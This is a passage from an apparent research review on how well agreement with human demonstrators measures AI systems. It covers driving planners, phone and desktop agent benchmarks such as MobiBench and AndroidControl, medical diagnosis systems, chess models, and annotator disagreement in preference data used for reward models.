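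That is still better than displacement error, which favours a planner that copies the human's mistake. Under NAVSIM's exception, a planner that obeys the rule scores no worse on that rule than one that breaks it.

### What simulators can establish

The closed-loop evidence here comes mainly from simulation, which is best at isolating causes. Zhang and colleagues changed the shape of a plan while keeping the planner and scenes the same, and Gao and colleagues turned a car by exactly four degrees. Neither experiment would be practical or safe in city traffic.

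Simulated success rates are a much weaker guide to how safely a system would drive on a real road. Dauner and colleagues list several artefacts in nuPlan. Recorded traffic doesn't react to the car under test, which makes other drivers look too aggressive, while simulated traffic is unrealistically passive. If the planner drives faster than the human did, objects can suddenly appear in front of it. Even the human drive's score drops from 94 to 80 when traffic reacts, probably in part because the replayed car can't respond to the other cars' new movements.

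Results also depend heavily on the simulator. In the turning tests, WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns in HUGSIM and 9% in AlpaSim. Developers had trained or evaluated five of the planners on one of the benchmarks. Those planners passed an average of 64% of turns on that benchmark, compared with 36% on the other two. Some of that difference may come from the developers' choices and some from each simulator's image quality or physics.

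Physical tests of the same question are rare and small. Aich and colleagues drove a remote-controlled car through a pedestrian plaza, using simpler networks than in the CARLA simulator. The plain average difference between the network's commands and the human's correlated best with the driving score, followed by their uncertainty-weighted error, which had been the best measure in the simulator.

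## Phone and computer tasks re-checked for other valid actions

Phone and computer screens offer a limited number of buttons, fields and menus, so a person can mark every action that would advance the task. This is much harder to do for a car or a robot arm. Several research teams have marked screens this way, which gives direct estimates of how much valid behaviour an agreement score misses for agents that operate screens.

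### Scoring against a recorded path

The usual offline test compares each of the agent's actions with the annotator's. It keeps the agent on the recorded path and gives it a summary of the annotator's earlier actions as its history.

Qu and colleagues still scored agents by their agreement with a single annotator in 2026. Their toolkit, GUIEvalKit, supports more than 30 models and five collections of recorded phone tasks. On their own collection, HyperTrack, the models they tested exactly matched the annotator on 54% to 78% of steps.

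Some mismatches occur only because agents have different commands available. One agent may launch an app with an "open" command, while another taps its icon. Qu and colleagues exclude steps where the model's action has no equivalent in the benchmark, and on two of the five collections they ignore the opening step.

Such conventions can change a ranking. Im and colleagues tested four small models and found that UI-TARS-1.5 completed the most tasks, 7.7%, while GUI-Owl completed none. When they ignored the actions for opening an app and declaring a task finished, GUI-Owl completed 36% and UI-TARS-1.5 completed 32%. They suspect the models had too little training on these two actions, since each occurs only once per task.

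### A second look at 118 mismatches

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2024) reported an early re-check in *CoCo-Agent*. They tested their phone agent on Android in the Wild, a large collection of recorded phone tasks. In one part of the collection, 118 of the agent's first 500 actions differed from the recording. They compared each of these 118 actions with the goal, the previous action, the current screen and the next recorded screen.

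Only 54 of the 118 clearly contradicted the recorded task. The other 64 were consistent with the goal, and 25 of those could have led to a screen similar to the one the annotator reached next. For example, after typing a search query, a user can press enter, tap the magnifying glass or tap a suggested query, and all three bring up results.

Counting all 64 actions as correct raises the agent's accuracy from 76.4% to 89.2%. The result depends on what counts as correct, because an action can be consistent with the goal without making progress toward it. Counting only the 25 actions that lead to a similar screen gives an accuracy of 81.4%.

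Ma and colleagues re-checked only the mismatches, so the 89.2% also depends on all 382 matches being right. Some probably weren't, because recorded tasks contain mistakes and the matching rule accepted a tap up to 14% of the screen away from the recorded one. On a screen 15 cm tall, that can be about 2 cm, enough to reach a different button. The sample was also narrow. Tasks in this part of the collection average nine steps, so 500 actions cover only about 55 tasks.

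### Listing valid actions in advance

Im and colleagues marked the alternatives before they tested any agent. Their benchmark, MobiBench (December 2025), has 508 tasks in 66 apps. It keeps one recorded path per task and adds other valid actions on each screen. They built it in four stages:

1. The researchers took tasks, screenshots and recorded actions from four existing collections. The recorded action on each screen became the default.
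2. Two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed every action that might advance the task.
3. Annotators without special training removed wrong proposals and added valid actions that the models had missed.
4. Three annotators independently checked each step, and a majority vote decided which actions to keep.

In pilot studies, annotators found it hard to list valid actions from scratch but were good at rejecting wrong ones, which is a sensible reason to start with proposals from models. But if annotators struggle to think of actions themselves, some valid actions that both models overlooked will stay off the list. The list may also favour agents built on models similar to the two that wrote the proposals. Im and colleagues ran most of their tests with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and one of the models that wrote the proposals was also from OpenAI.

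The prompt slightly inflates the count of valid actions because it required the models to list both tapping a search field and typing into it. One way of searching can therefore count as two valid actions.

A majority vote removes most individual slips. If each annotator independently accepted 10% of invalid actions, only 2.8% would get past the vote. The vote doesn't help when annotators share a misunderstanding about an unfamiliar app. They can't discover the mistake from the recordings either, because the recordings show only the screen that followed the default action.

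### How often a valid action loses credit

Im and colleagues report an average of 2.95 valid actions per screen and conclude that scoring against a single recorded path has up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action. That figure is 1 − 1/2.95, which is the chance for an agent that picks evenly among the valid actions. The chance is much lower for an agent that usually takes the same route as the annotators, while an agent that habitually takes a different valid route could be penalised every time.

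Even for an agent that picks evenly among the valid actions, 66% is too high unless every screen has the same number of them. Suppose half the screens have one valid action and the other half have an average of 4.9. The overall average is still 2.95, but the agent never loses credit on the first half and loses it 80% of the time on the second, which comes to 40% overall.

Real agents seem to lose far less credit. In Ma and colleagues' re-check, 64 (14%) of the 446 actions that were acceptable by the looser standard went uncredited.

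MobiBench's results allow a similar estimate. The best GPT-4.1 agent passed 42.7% of tasks when any listed action counted as correct and 27.4% when only the default, recorded action did. It therefore followed the recorded path at every step in about 64% of the tasks it passed. If the chance of leaving the path was the same at each step, and these tasks took five to eight steps, the stricter scoring denied the agent credit for only about 5% to 9% of its valid actions. An agent choosing with equal probability among 2.95 valid actions at each step would follow the whole recorded path in fewer than 0.5% of five-step tasks.

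Agents evidently choose the same actions as annotators much more often than they would if they chose evenly among the valid actions. The small losses still add up over a task, and here they removed more than a third of the agent's successes.

### Comparing MobiBench with live runs

To test the benchmark, Im and colleagues used 105 tasks from AndroidWorld, which runs apps on emulated phones and checks the result automatically. They ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 and had three people judge its live runs. The table groups tasks by the average number of elements on their screens: 25 or fewer, 26 to 40, and more than 40.

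| Share of tasks passed | All tasks | Simple screens | Moderate screens | Complex screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, live runs | 32.3% | 46.5% | 24.4% | 17.4% |
| AndroidWorld's automatic checks, live runs | 30.6% | 44.6% | 23.2% | 14.6% |
| One recorded path | 16.2% | 20.9% | 6.5% | 29.2% |
| MobiBench | 34.0% | 41.9% | 21.7% | 47.9% |

The single recorded path understated the agent's success by 16.09 percentage points, or about half. MobiBench came within two points of the judges.

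Im and colleagues describe this as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, but the figure compares only the two overall averages. The gap between 33.97% and the judges' 32.27% is 5.3% of the judges' figure, which leaves about 94.7%. This doesn't measure how often MobiBench and the judges gave the same verdict on a task. It would be 100% even if each had passed a completely different third of the tasks.

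The breakdown suggests that errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the 16 tasks with complex screens, MobiBench's pass rate was nearly three times the judges'. On the other 89 tasks, it was somewhat lower than the judges', at 31.5% against 35.1%. One likely reason is that a single invalid action fails a task on MobiBench, whereas an agent on a live phone can go back and correct itself.

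The high figure on complex screens has more to do with how MobiBench handles alternative actions. When an agent chooses a valid action other than the default, the benchmark gives it credit, shows it the next screen on the default path and rewrites its history as if it had taken the default action. In the flight-booking example, an agent that taps the shortcut for exploring trips would next see the search page, and its history would show that it tapped the search button.

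Rewriting the history keeps it consistent with the screen, but the agent never has to finish the route it chose. Im and colleagues point out that annotators tend to record the shortest route, so putting an agent back on the default path makes its task easier. Scoring one action at a time can also miss an agent that is making no progress. If scrolling is acceptable on several screens in a row, an agent that only scrolls passes all of those steps.

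Scoring against the single recorded path also gave too high a score on complex screens, 29.2% against 17.4%. Failing to credit valid alternatives can only lower a score, so the score was probably too high because replaying the recorded screens made these tasks easier. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were 16 tasks with three runs of each.

### Written alternatives and merged recordings

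AgentNetBench, the desktop benchmark in *OpenCUA*, has 100 Windows and macOS tasks that average 17.6 steps, with alternative actions marked by hand. It has 2,143 actions in total, or about 1.2 per step if that total includes the alternatives, compared with 2.95 in MobiBench. Phone and desktop tasks differ, but some of the gap may come from the method, since people writing alternatives from scratch tend to miss some.

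For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded whole alternative routes through a task instead. They collected 249 requests for smartphone help from older adults in China and used 119 of them for offline tests. Annotators carried out these tasks on real phones, producing several valid recordings of the same task. The researchers then merged the recordings into a graph, in which matching screens become a single point and each action becomes an arrow to the next screen. An agent passes if its actions follow arrows to the final point and it then declares the task finished.

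| Benchmark | Where the alternatives come from | What the agent sees after a valid alternative |
|---|---|---|
| MobiBench | Models propose them, annotators filter and vote | The next screen on the default path |
| AgentNetBench | The developers write them by hand | The next recorded screen |
| ElderBench, offline tasks | Annotators carry out several routes | The screen that the alternative led to |

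On ElderBench, an agent that takes a recorded alternative has to complete that route, without needing to have its history rewritten. Merging recordings can also create routes that no annotator took from start to finish. If two recordings share a screen halfway through, there are four possible routes, because the agent can start on either recording and finish on either. This could go wrong if the screens look the same but earlier choices differ, for example if the shopping basket already contains an item in only one recording.

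The graph's main weakness is that it has no arrows for actions that no annotator recorded, so an agent that takes one fails even if the action was sensible. MobiBench can accept an action that nobody has carried out if annotators judge it valid from the screenshot.

No agent passed more than 31.1% of ElderBench's offline tasks, while the best passed 76.2% of the other 130 tasks, which ran on live apps. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the graph's strictness may explain part of the difference, but the two sets also contain different tasks and apps. GUI-Owl-1.5 beat UI-Venus-1.5 on the live tasks, 68.5% to 50.8%, but lost to it offline, 20.2% to 31.1%. Measuring how many valid actions the graph misses would require scoring the same tasks both ways.

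### Offline scores and live success

A benchmark that understates every agent can still be useful if it puts them in the right order. *OpenCUA* reports a "clear positive correlation" between AgentNetBench and success on OSWorld, a benchmark of live desktop tasks, with a limit of 15 steps per task. It describes the relation as a power law but gives no coefficient in the text. Five models appear in both of its lists of results:

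| Model | AgentNetBench, steps correct | OSWorld-Verified, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |

The rank correlation for these five is 0.9, with one pair in the wrong order. The reversal may be due to chance, since OpenCUA-7B's success rate ranged from 23.1% to 26.2% over three live runs. It may also be due to training, because OpenCUA-7B was trained on the collection of demonstrations that the benchmark's tasks came from.

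Another possible cause is that averaging over steps hides the ones that matter most. OpenCUA-7B was better than OpenAI CUA at clicking in the right place (79% against 72%) but much worse at ending a task at the right moment (44% against 80%). Ending is only one step in about eighteen, so it has little effect on the average, although stopping too early can ruin a live task.

The table also shows that small differences in step accuracy can matter a lot. The best model's step score is only about 1.2 times the worst model's, but its live success rate is ten times as high.

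AgentNetBench accepts alternatives, so its results don't show whether a single recorded action would rank agents equally well. Yang and colleagues provide stronger support for the idea that it would. During training, their phone and web agent proposes a group of actions for each recorded screen and is rewarded for those that match the demonstrator's. Training then makes the actions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If two of eight proposals match the recording and the other six are valid alternatives, training makes all six less likely.

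A penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits this effect. With the penalty, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between offline scores and live success, compared with 0.63 without it. This fits their theorem relating match rates to task success. The 0.89 is high for a score that accepts only one action per step, but both figures come from their own training experiments, so they are weaker evidence about agents from different developers.

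The result matters for many recent projects because they leave the penalty out. Qu and colleagues left it out when they trained a model on HyperTrack with rewards for matching the annotator. Their model matched held-out recordings more often than one trained by ordinary imitation, especially in apps that were new to it. Some of that gain may be real skill, but some may come from the model giving up valid alternatives in favour of the annotators' habits, which can carry over to new apps.

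Qu and colleagues also tested letting an agent keep its own reasoning and action in its history, instead of the annotator's version, wherever its action matched the recording. Across six models, the step scores then tracked success on AndroidWorld more closely. The change raised the average scores of eight models by between 0.05 and 3.7 points and moved Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct from sixth place to fourth.

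### When one recorded path is enough

Scoring against a single recorded path ranks two agents correctly if the better agent's lead is larger than the credit it loses beyond what the other agent loses. In MobiBench, GPT-4.1 passed 27.4% of tasks and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini passed 23.0% when only the default actions were accepted. With all the listed actions accepted, they passed 42.7% and 32.7%. GPT-4.1 ranked higher both times, but scoring against the single path reduced its lead from 10 points to about 4.

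The better agent lost 15.4 points and the weaker one 9.7. If another pair of agents lost credit in the same way, a better agent with a true lead of less than 5.7 points would score below the weaker one. One recorded path is therefore good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, and probably to compare versions of one model if their training didn't reward them for matching demonstrators. It also works where the instruction leaves little choice.

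Agreement with a single demonstrator is a poor way to compare agents whose choices vary by different amounts. Qu and colleagues found that several models did worse when they reasoned in writing before acting. One version of MiMo-VL exactly matched the recorded action on 72.2% of HyperTrack steps with reasoning and 78.0% without. They also sampled three other models 512 times on each of 3,438 screens and found that reasoning spread the models' choices over more actions. They interpret the lower probability of the recorded action as a loss of stability, but a wider spread over valid actions would lower that probability too.

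On MobiBench, which also accepts the listed alternatives as correct, GPT-5.1 passed 40.6% of tasks without reasoning and 44.3% with the most reasoning. This doesn't refute Qu and colleagues' interpretation, because the model and tasks were different. Repeating Ma and colleagues' re-check on the same model with and without reasoning would test it directly. A sample of 500 actions like theirs would require one or two hundred judgements per version and would estimate the share of uncredited valid actions to within about three percentage points, provided the actions came from many different tasks.

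## Mistakes, habits and unwritten knowledge in human demonstrations

People who re-check phone tasks mostly look for other valid actions and assume the recorded one is correct. But the demonstrator sometimes taps the wrong button, and may do the same task differently a month later. Mistakes and changes in habit can affect an agreement score differently.

A slip is an isolated mistake, such as tapping the neighbouring button. A systematic error recurs whenever the same situation arises, for instance because an annotator wrongly believes that the back arrow saves a form. A habit is a consistent choice among acceptable actions, such as always starting from the search bar. Inconsistency means that the same person makes different choices in the same situation.

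| | Does it recur when the person repeats the task? | Can a model learn it from recordings? | Main effect on agreement scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | rarely | no | lowers all good policies by about the same amount |
| Systematic error | yes | yes | rewards policies that copy the error |
| Habit | yes | yes | penalises policies with other habits |
| Inconsistency | no | only the proportions | limits the highest possible score |

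Suppose each screen has one correct action and the annotator gets 10% of screens wrong, so an agent that is always right scores 90%. If the errors are random slips, nothing on the screen predicts them, and a model trained to imitate the annotator can't score much above 90%. If the errors are systematic, the imitator can learn them and score 100%, above the agent that is always right. The annotator's overall error rate is therefore not enough to determine whether agreement ranks agents correctly.

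Correct demonstrations can also be poor teaching. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) list ambiguous demonstrations and situations the teacher never shows as problems, along with unsuccessful demonstrations. In their example, a robot learns to remove unhealthy plants from a tray. A teacher who only picks plants from the front row makes no mistake, but the robot gets no example for the back. In two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, feedback on what the robot had learned improved teaching efficiency by about 169% to 180% over unguided teaching. Some weaknesses of human demonstrations evidently come from people not knowing what the learner needs.

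### Testing the same person twice

A repeat test measures inconsistency directly. Suppose a person chooses option i with probability pᵢ in some situation. As with two different people, two independent attempts agree with probability r = Σpᵢ², and no system can match a recording more often than p_max, the probability of the most likely choice. This lies between two limits:

r ≤ p_max ≤ √r.

The right-hand limit holds because p_max² is one of the terms in the sum. The left-hand limit holds because r is a weighted average of the pᵢ and so can't exceed the largest of them. Both limits still hold after averaging over many situations.

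If someone repeats 81% of their choices, no system can be expected to match more than 90% of them. A score of 95% would suggest luck or test recordings that leaked into the training data. The true ceiling may be lower than 90%, because people who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, which raises the repeat rate.

Repeat tests can't detect systematic errors. A demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time has a repeat rate of 100%. To find those errors, a researcher needs a more accurate reference than the demonstrator.

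Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) made such a comparison in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*. 115 pathologists each diagnosed 60 biopsies, and a panel of three specialists settled on a reference diagnosis for every case. The pathologists matched the panel in 75% of 6,900 readings. In a follow-up, *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), Jackson, Frederick and colleagues had pathologists read the same slides again at least nine months later.

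| Diagnosis | Individual matched the panel | Same pathologist, same diagnosis twice |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells, not cancer) | 48% | 53% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 84% |

For atypia, pathologists disagreed with themselves almost as often as with the panel, so inconsistency probably explains much of the mismatch. Part of it was also systematic, since when the panel diagnosed atypia, individual pathologists gave a milder diagnosis in 35% of readings and a more serious one in 17%. A system that always reproduced the panel's diagnosis would match a single pathologist on only 48% of these cases.

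The panel is a better standard than one reader, but it can still be wrong. Its members agreed unanimously on only 75% of the cases before discussing them. The researchers included more difficult cases than a pathologist normally sees, so agreement would be higher in routine work.

### Wrong steps in AndroidControl

Yang and colleagues put the error rate in AndroidControl at about 20%. According to *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (2025), annotators turned a generic task into a specific instruction, then carried it out on a real phone in an app they chose. Each step has a screenshot, the position of the touch, any typed text and a short description of the action. An error can therefore come from the annotator or from the recording, and a benchmark user can't always tell which.

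Yang and colleagues discarded 102 of the 500 steps they checked, or about 20%. Sampling error alone leaves a range of about 17% to 24% for the share they would discard across all steps. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), which introduced AndroidControl, describes a simpler safeguard. Its training data leave out taps that fall on no screen element, but this filter does not catch taps on the wrong button.

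Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, estimate that about 30% of items are flawed. Their figure also includes unclear tasks and steps with several valid actions, so it is compatible with the 20%. They ran three agents and treated an item as suspect if all three failed it. A language model then diagnosed the fault and proposed a correction, and experts reviewed a random sample of its proposals. With the corrections, the best models' scores on the harder tasks rose from around 60% to nearly 75%.

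Part of that rise comes from a looser matching rule, which accepts a tap anywhere on the right element. The way items were selected for review also favours the three agents. All three had scored zero on the suspect items, so corrections could raise their scores but not lower them. If any of the three matched a wrong recording, the item was not reviewed, even though these are the items that reward a policy for being wrong.

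A fairer audit would include items on which the agent and the annotator agree. *AMEX* (2024) comes closer to this for Android in the Wild. It describes two samples of recordings, one on which an agent had scored badly and one drawn at random from the rest. In some cases, annotators marked both the agent's action and the recorded one as correct, even though the two actions used different screen elements.

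Yang and colleagues' filter for training data has a similar bias to the three-agent rule. They ran a model ten times on each step and dropped the step if fewer than three outputs matched the annotator. This and a check on tap positions left about 81,000 of 170,000 steps from seven collections. If error rates in the other collections resemble AndroidControl's, most of the discarded steps were correct. Some were probably just hard, and others may have recorded a good but unusual way to do the task.

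On their cleaned test sample, GPT-5 and a second model that located buttons matched 61.3% of the recorded actions when given only the overall goal, and 86.2% when given the written instruction for each step. The 25-point difference comes from the choice of route, and includes both bad plans and good plans that the annotator didn't follow. Most of the remaining 14% must have other causes, such as misplaced taps and label errors that the cleaning missed.

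### When the system is better than its reference

A more accurate demonstrator usually makes agreement more informative, but a system that is much more accurate than the demonstrator cannot get a high agreement score.

MAI-DxO questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

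Let a be the system's accuracy and h the physician's, on the same cases. Whenever exactly one of them is right, they have given different diagnoses. This happens in at least |a − h| of the cases, so

agreement ≤ 1 − |a − h|.

With a = 0.83 and h = 0.36, the limit on agreement is 53%. The system is very unlikely to reach it, because it would have to be right on every case the physician got right (36%) and give the same wrong diagnosis as the physician on every case the system missed (17%). If the two succeeded independently of each other, both would be right on 30% of cases and both wrong on 11%, so they would agree on between 30% and 41%, depending on how often their wrong diagnoses matched.

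Any agreement score above 53% with these physicians would require a less accurate system. Agreement of 80% would require accuracy between 16% and 56%. A perfect system would agree with them only 36% of the time.

The limit depends on the size of the gap. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds results for physicians working without reference materials and for more typical emergency cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports on a separate study that tested an OpenAI model and counted close-to-correct diagnoses as successes.

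| Cases | System right | Physicians right | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 53% |
| Hard cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 39% |
| Emergency cases, MAI-DxO | 80% | 47% | 67% |
| Emergency cases, OpenAI model | 67% | 55% | 88% |

Microsoft could measure the difference because it didn't use the physicians as the reference. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same benchmark, describes scoring answers against the final diagnosis in the published case. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or above counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Doctors checked 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict.

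The published cases had the same limitation as a recorded phone task, since they contained only the tests that the original doctors had ordered. At first, the simulation answered other requests with "Not Available". Nori and colleagues noticed that this showed which requests the original doctors had not made and discouraged valid alternative reasoning, so they changed the simulation to invent a plausible result that fitted the case. When physicians reviewed 508 of the simulation's answers, real and invented, they flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

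EconoTimes notes that the comparison involved individual physicians, not specialist teams, and that simulated cases don't show how patients would fare. Neither point affects the bound, which depends only on the two accuracy rates.

### Bad planning or unusual goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an evaluator can't spot mistakes from behaviour without further assumptions. If they are right, an evaluator who has no published diagnosis to check against needs such assumptions.

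Suppose someone buys an expensive flight when a cheaper one is on the screen. They may have wanted the cheaper one and missed it, or wanted the expensive one for a reason nobody recorded, such as a flexible ticket. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even knowing what someone would do in every situation is not enough to tell a mistake from a preference. Seeing the same person buy flexible tickets elsewhere would therefore not be enough to settle why they chose this one.

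They treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which is whatever process turns the goal into actions. At least three other explanations always fit the same behaviour as the true one:

- The person plans perfectly, and their only goal is to do exactly what they do.
- The person has no goal, and the planner produces these actions regardless.
- The person has the opposite of their real goal and plans in the opposite way, so that the two reversals cancel out.

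Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule these out, absurd as they sound. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A program containing the true goal and planner can also generate the person's behaviour, with a short extra instruction to run the planner on the goal. The shortest description of the behaviour is therefore at most slightly longer than the true explanation. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that description, so it can't be much longer than the true one either. It may well be shorter, because it doesn't have to separate what the person wants from how they reason.

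When an agreement score counts a mismatch, the recordings can't show whether the demonstrator or the system made the error, because a flight that looks like a mistake under one goal is correct under another.

One reply is that the missing assumptions may be modest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions about what counts as a mistake would solve the problem, and deny only that observation can supply them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues assumed either that the researcher knows the goal in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They then trained a neural network to learn how simulated demonstrators planned. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the losses from the network's inaccurate planning outweighed the method's gains.

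A more practical reply is that many benchmarks supply the goal. An AndroidControl annotator wrote down the task, so a reviewer can compare each tap with the instruction. If someone presses "undo" and chooses again, nearly everyone would consider the first choice a mistake. Strictly speaking, the instruction and the "undo" are also behaviour, and an absurd explanation could account for them too. But evaluators already rely on the assumption that people usually mean what they write.

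The simplicity result also holds only up to a fixed difference in program length, which depends on the programming language. It rules out a general guarantee that the simplest explanation is the true one, but doesn't show that a particular method will go wrong on a particular task. The difficulty is most serious when the instruction leaves a lot open, as "book me a flight" does.

### Constraints nobody wrote down

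The strongest argument for copying people is that they follow rules the evaluator forgot to list. The first version of the NAVSIM driving score had no rule on traffic lights, so a planner lost no points for driving through a red light at an empty crossing. Suppose the human driver braked evenly from 10 metres per second to a stop over four seconds, covering 20 metres. A plan that continues at the original speed covers 40 metres, so displacement error penalises it for ending 20 metres past the human's position. NAVSIM's developers later added a traffic-light rule, which the human drivers in the recordings had already been following.

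Physicians have also learned to hold back on ordering tests, which can be invasive and slow. In the 2025 experiments by Nori and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model was right far more often than physicians, but it ordered $7,850 of tests per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. The basic prompt asked for a diagnosis and didn't mention money, and ordering every test is a good strategy if only accuracy counts. Some of the physicians' lower spending may reflect giving up earlier.

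Once researchers have noticed such a constraint, they can usually state it explicitly. MAI-DxO includes a role that argues for cheaper tests, and one version diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at $2,397 per case. It spent less than the physicians without copying their diagnoses. The human records were valuable here because they showed that an accuracy score had left out cost.

The amount of unwritten knowledge in a recording depends on who made it. A driver on a public road has a strong reason to avoid a crash. *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* explains that many AndroidControl instructions came from invented people, with made-up addresses, hobbies and holiday plans. An annotator who books a trip for an invented person doesn't have to pay for it or go on it, so the choice of flight may not show much about what a real customer would accept.

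A large distance from the demonstrator is also hard to interpret by itself. It could mean that the system broke an unwritten rule, or that it passed a parked van on the other side. Agreement therefore works better as a reason to inspect an output than as its final grade. An output that passes every written check but differs from what all the recorded people did deserves a closer look. (Tests derived from one programmer's solution can have the opposite fault, since they may enforce details that the task never required.)

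### Chess

A chess program can be built to match human moves or to win. Stockfish is built to win, and it is rated at around 3,600 points on lists for computer programs. No human has reached 2,900. The two rating scales aren't strictly comparable, but Stockfish is clearly stronger than any human player.

Maia, introduced by McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, is a set of nine chess models built to predict the moves people actually play. Each was trained on online games between players of a similar rating, from 1100 to 1900. When tested on players at the rating they were trained on, the models predicted the move about half the time, while the best conventional engines reached about 46% at most. If the player blundered, the correct prediction is the blunder. This is useful for building a realistic sparring partner or finding out which mistakes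 a learner is likely to make.

Chess also lets researchers separate the demonstrator's errors from valid alternatives, because a strong engine can evaluate almost any move. When a policy's move differs from the human's, the engine can show whether it was better, worse or just as good. No comparable evaluator exists for phone tasks or driving.

The same researchers later tuned Maia to individual players and predicted their moves better than the general models did, so some of what had looked like noise was personal habit. The general models also play better than the people they learned from. A model that always picks the most common move avoids mistakes that only a few players make in a given position, but it repeats those that most players make.

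## Disagreement between annotators in preference data

For most questions people ask a chatbot, no tool can check the answers the way a chess engine can check moves, so developers collect preference data, in which annotators pick the better of two answers. Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score, which tends to be higher for the answers annotators picked. Finally, they train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores from the reward model.

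In preference data, the annotator is the demonstrator, and each choice between two answers is a single demonstration of judgement. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it favours the annotator's choice, so it measures agreement with the annotator. Each choice gives an evaluator less information than a recorded tap on a phone. A careful person's tap is at least one valid action, but a choice only ranks two answers, which may both be good or both be wrong.

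### How a split becomes a reward gap

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The predicted probability that an annotator picks response A over response B is 50% when their rewards are equal and 88% when A's reward is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, so if 60% of annotators pick A, the best gap between the rewards is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

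Two different populations can produce that split. In one, everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it 60% of the time. In the other, 60% of people firmly want A and 40% firmly want B. In both, the gap is 0.405 and two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But if a chatbot always gives answer A, hardly anyone in the first population would mind, while 40% of the second would get the answer they didn't want.

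Most datasets contain no repeated pairs, but showing annotators the same pair again would distinguish weak preferences from firm ones. Annotators with a weak preference would repeat their choice 52% of the time, while those with a firm preference would always repeat it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated 68% of their choices after three days.

For both populations, even a reward model that always predicts the majority preference would match single annotators on 60% of such items, which looks only slightly better than guessing.

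### Why annotators disagree

Public preference datasets used to have one annotator per pair, or to publish only a combined label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four annotators who chose an answer or a tie and said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators who scored the answers separately from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between the two scores, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant.

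They called a pair "diverging" if annotators favoured different answers, leaving out pairs where every preference was slight or a tie. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes, and had three of the team label 50 new pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

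| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
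| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the chatbot described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences and different readings of unclear requests influence more than 75% of the disagreements. The exact shares are uncertain because the three coders agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and because a visible difference in length may not be what decided an annotator's pick.

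### What reward models and judges did with divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and on every annotator's label separately, then tested them on 500 new MultiPref pairs. They also used a judge model to pick a winner or mark a tie. The two middle columns give the average probability that the reward model assigned to the answer it scored higher.

| MultiPref pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label | Judge named a winner |
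|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 73.1% |
| Most annotators chose a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 42.6% |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 73.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 76.0% |

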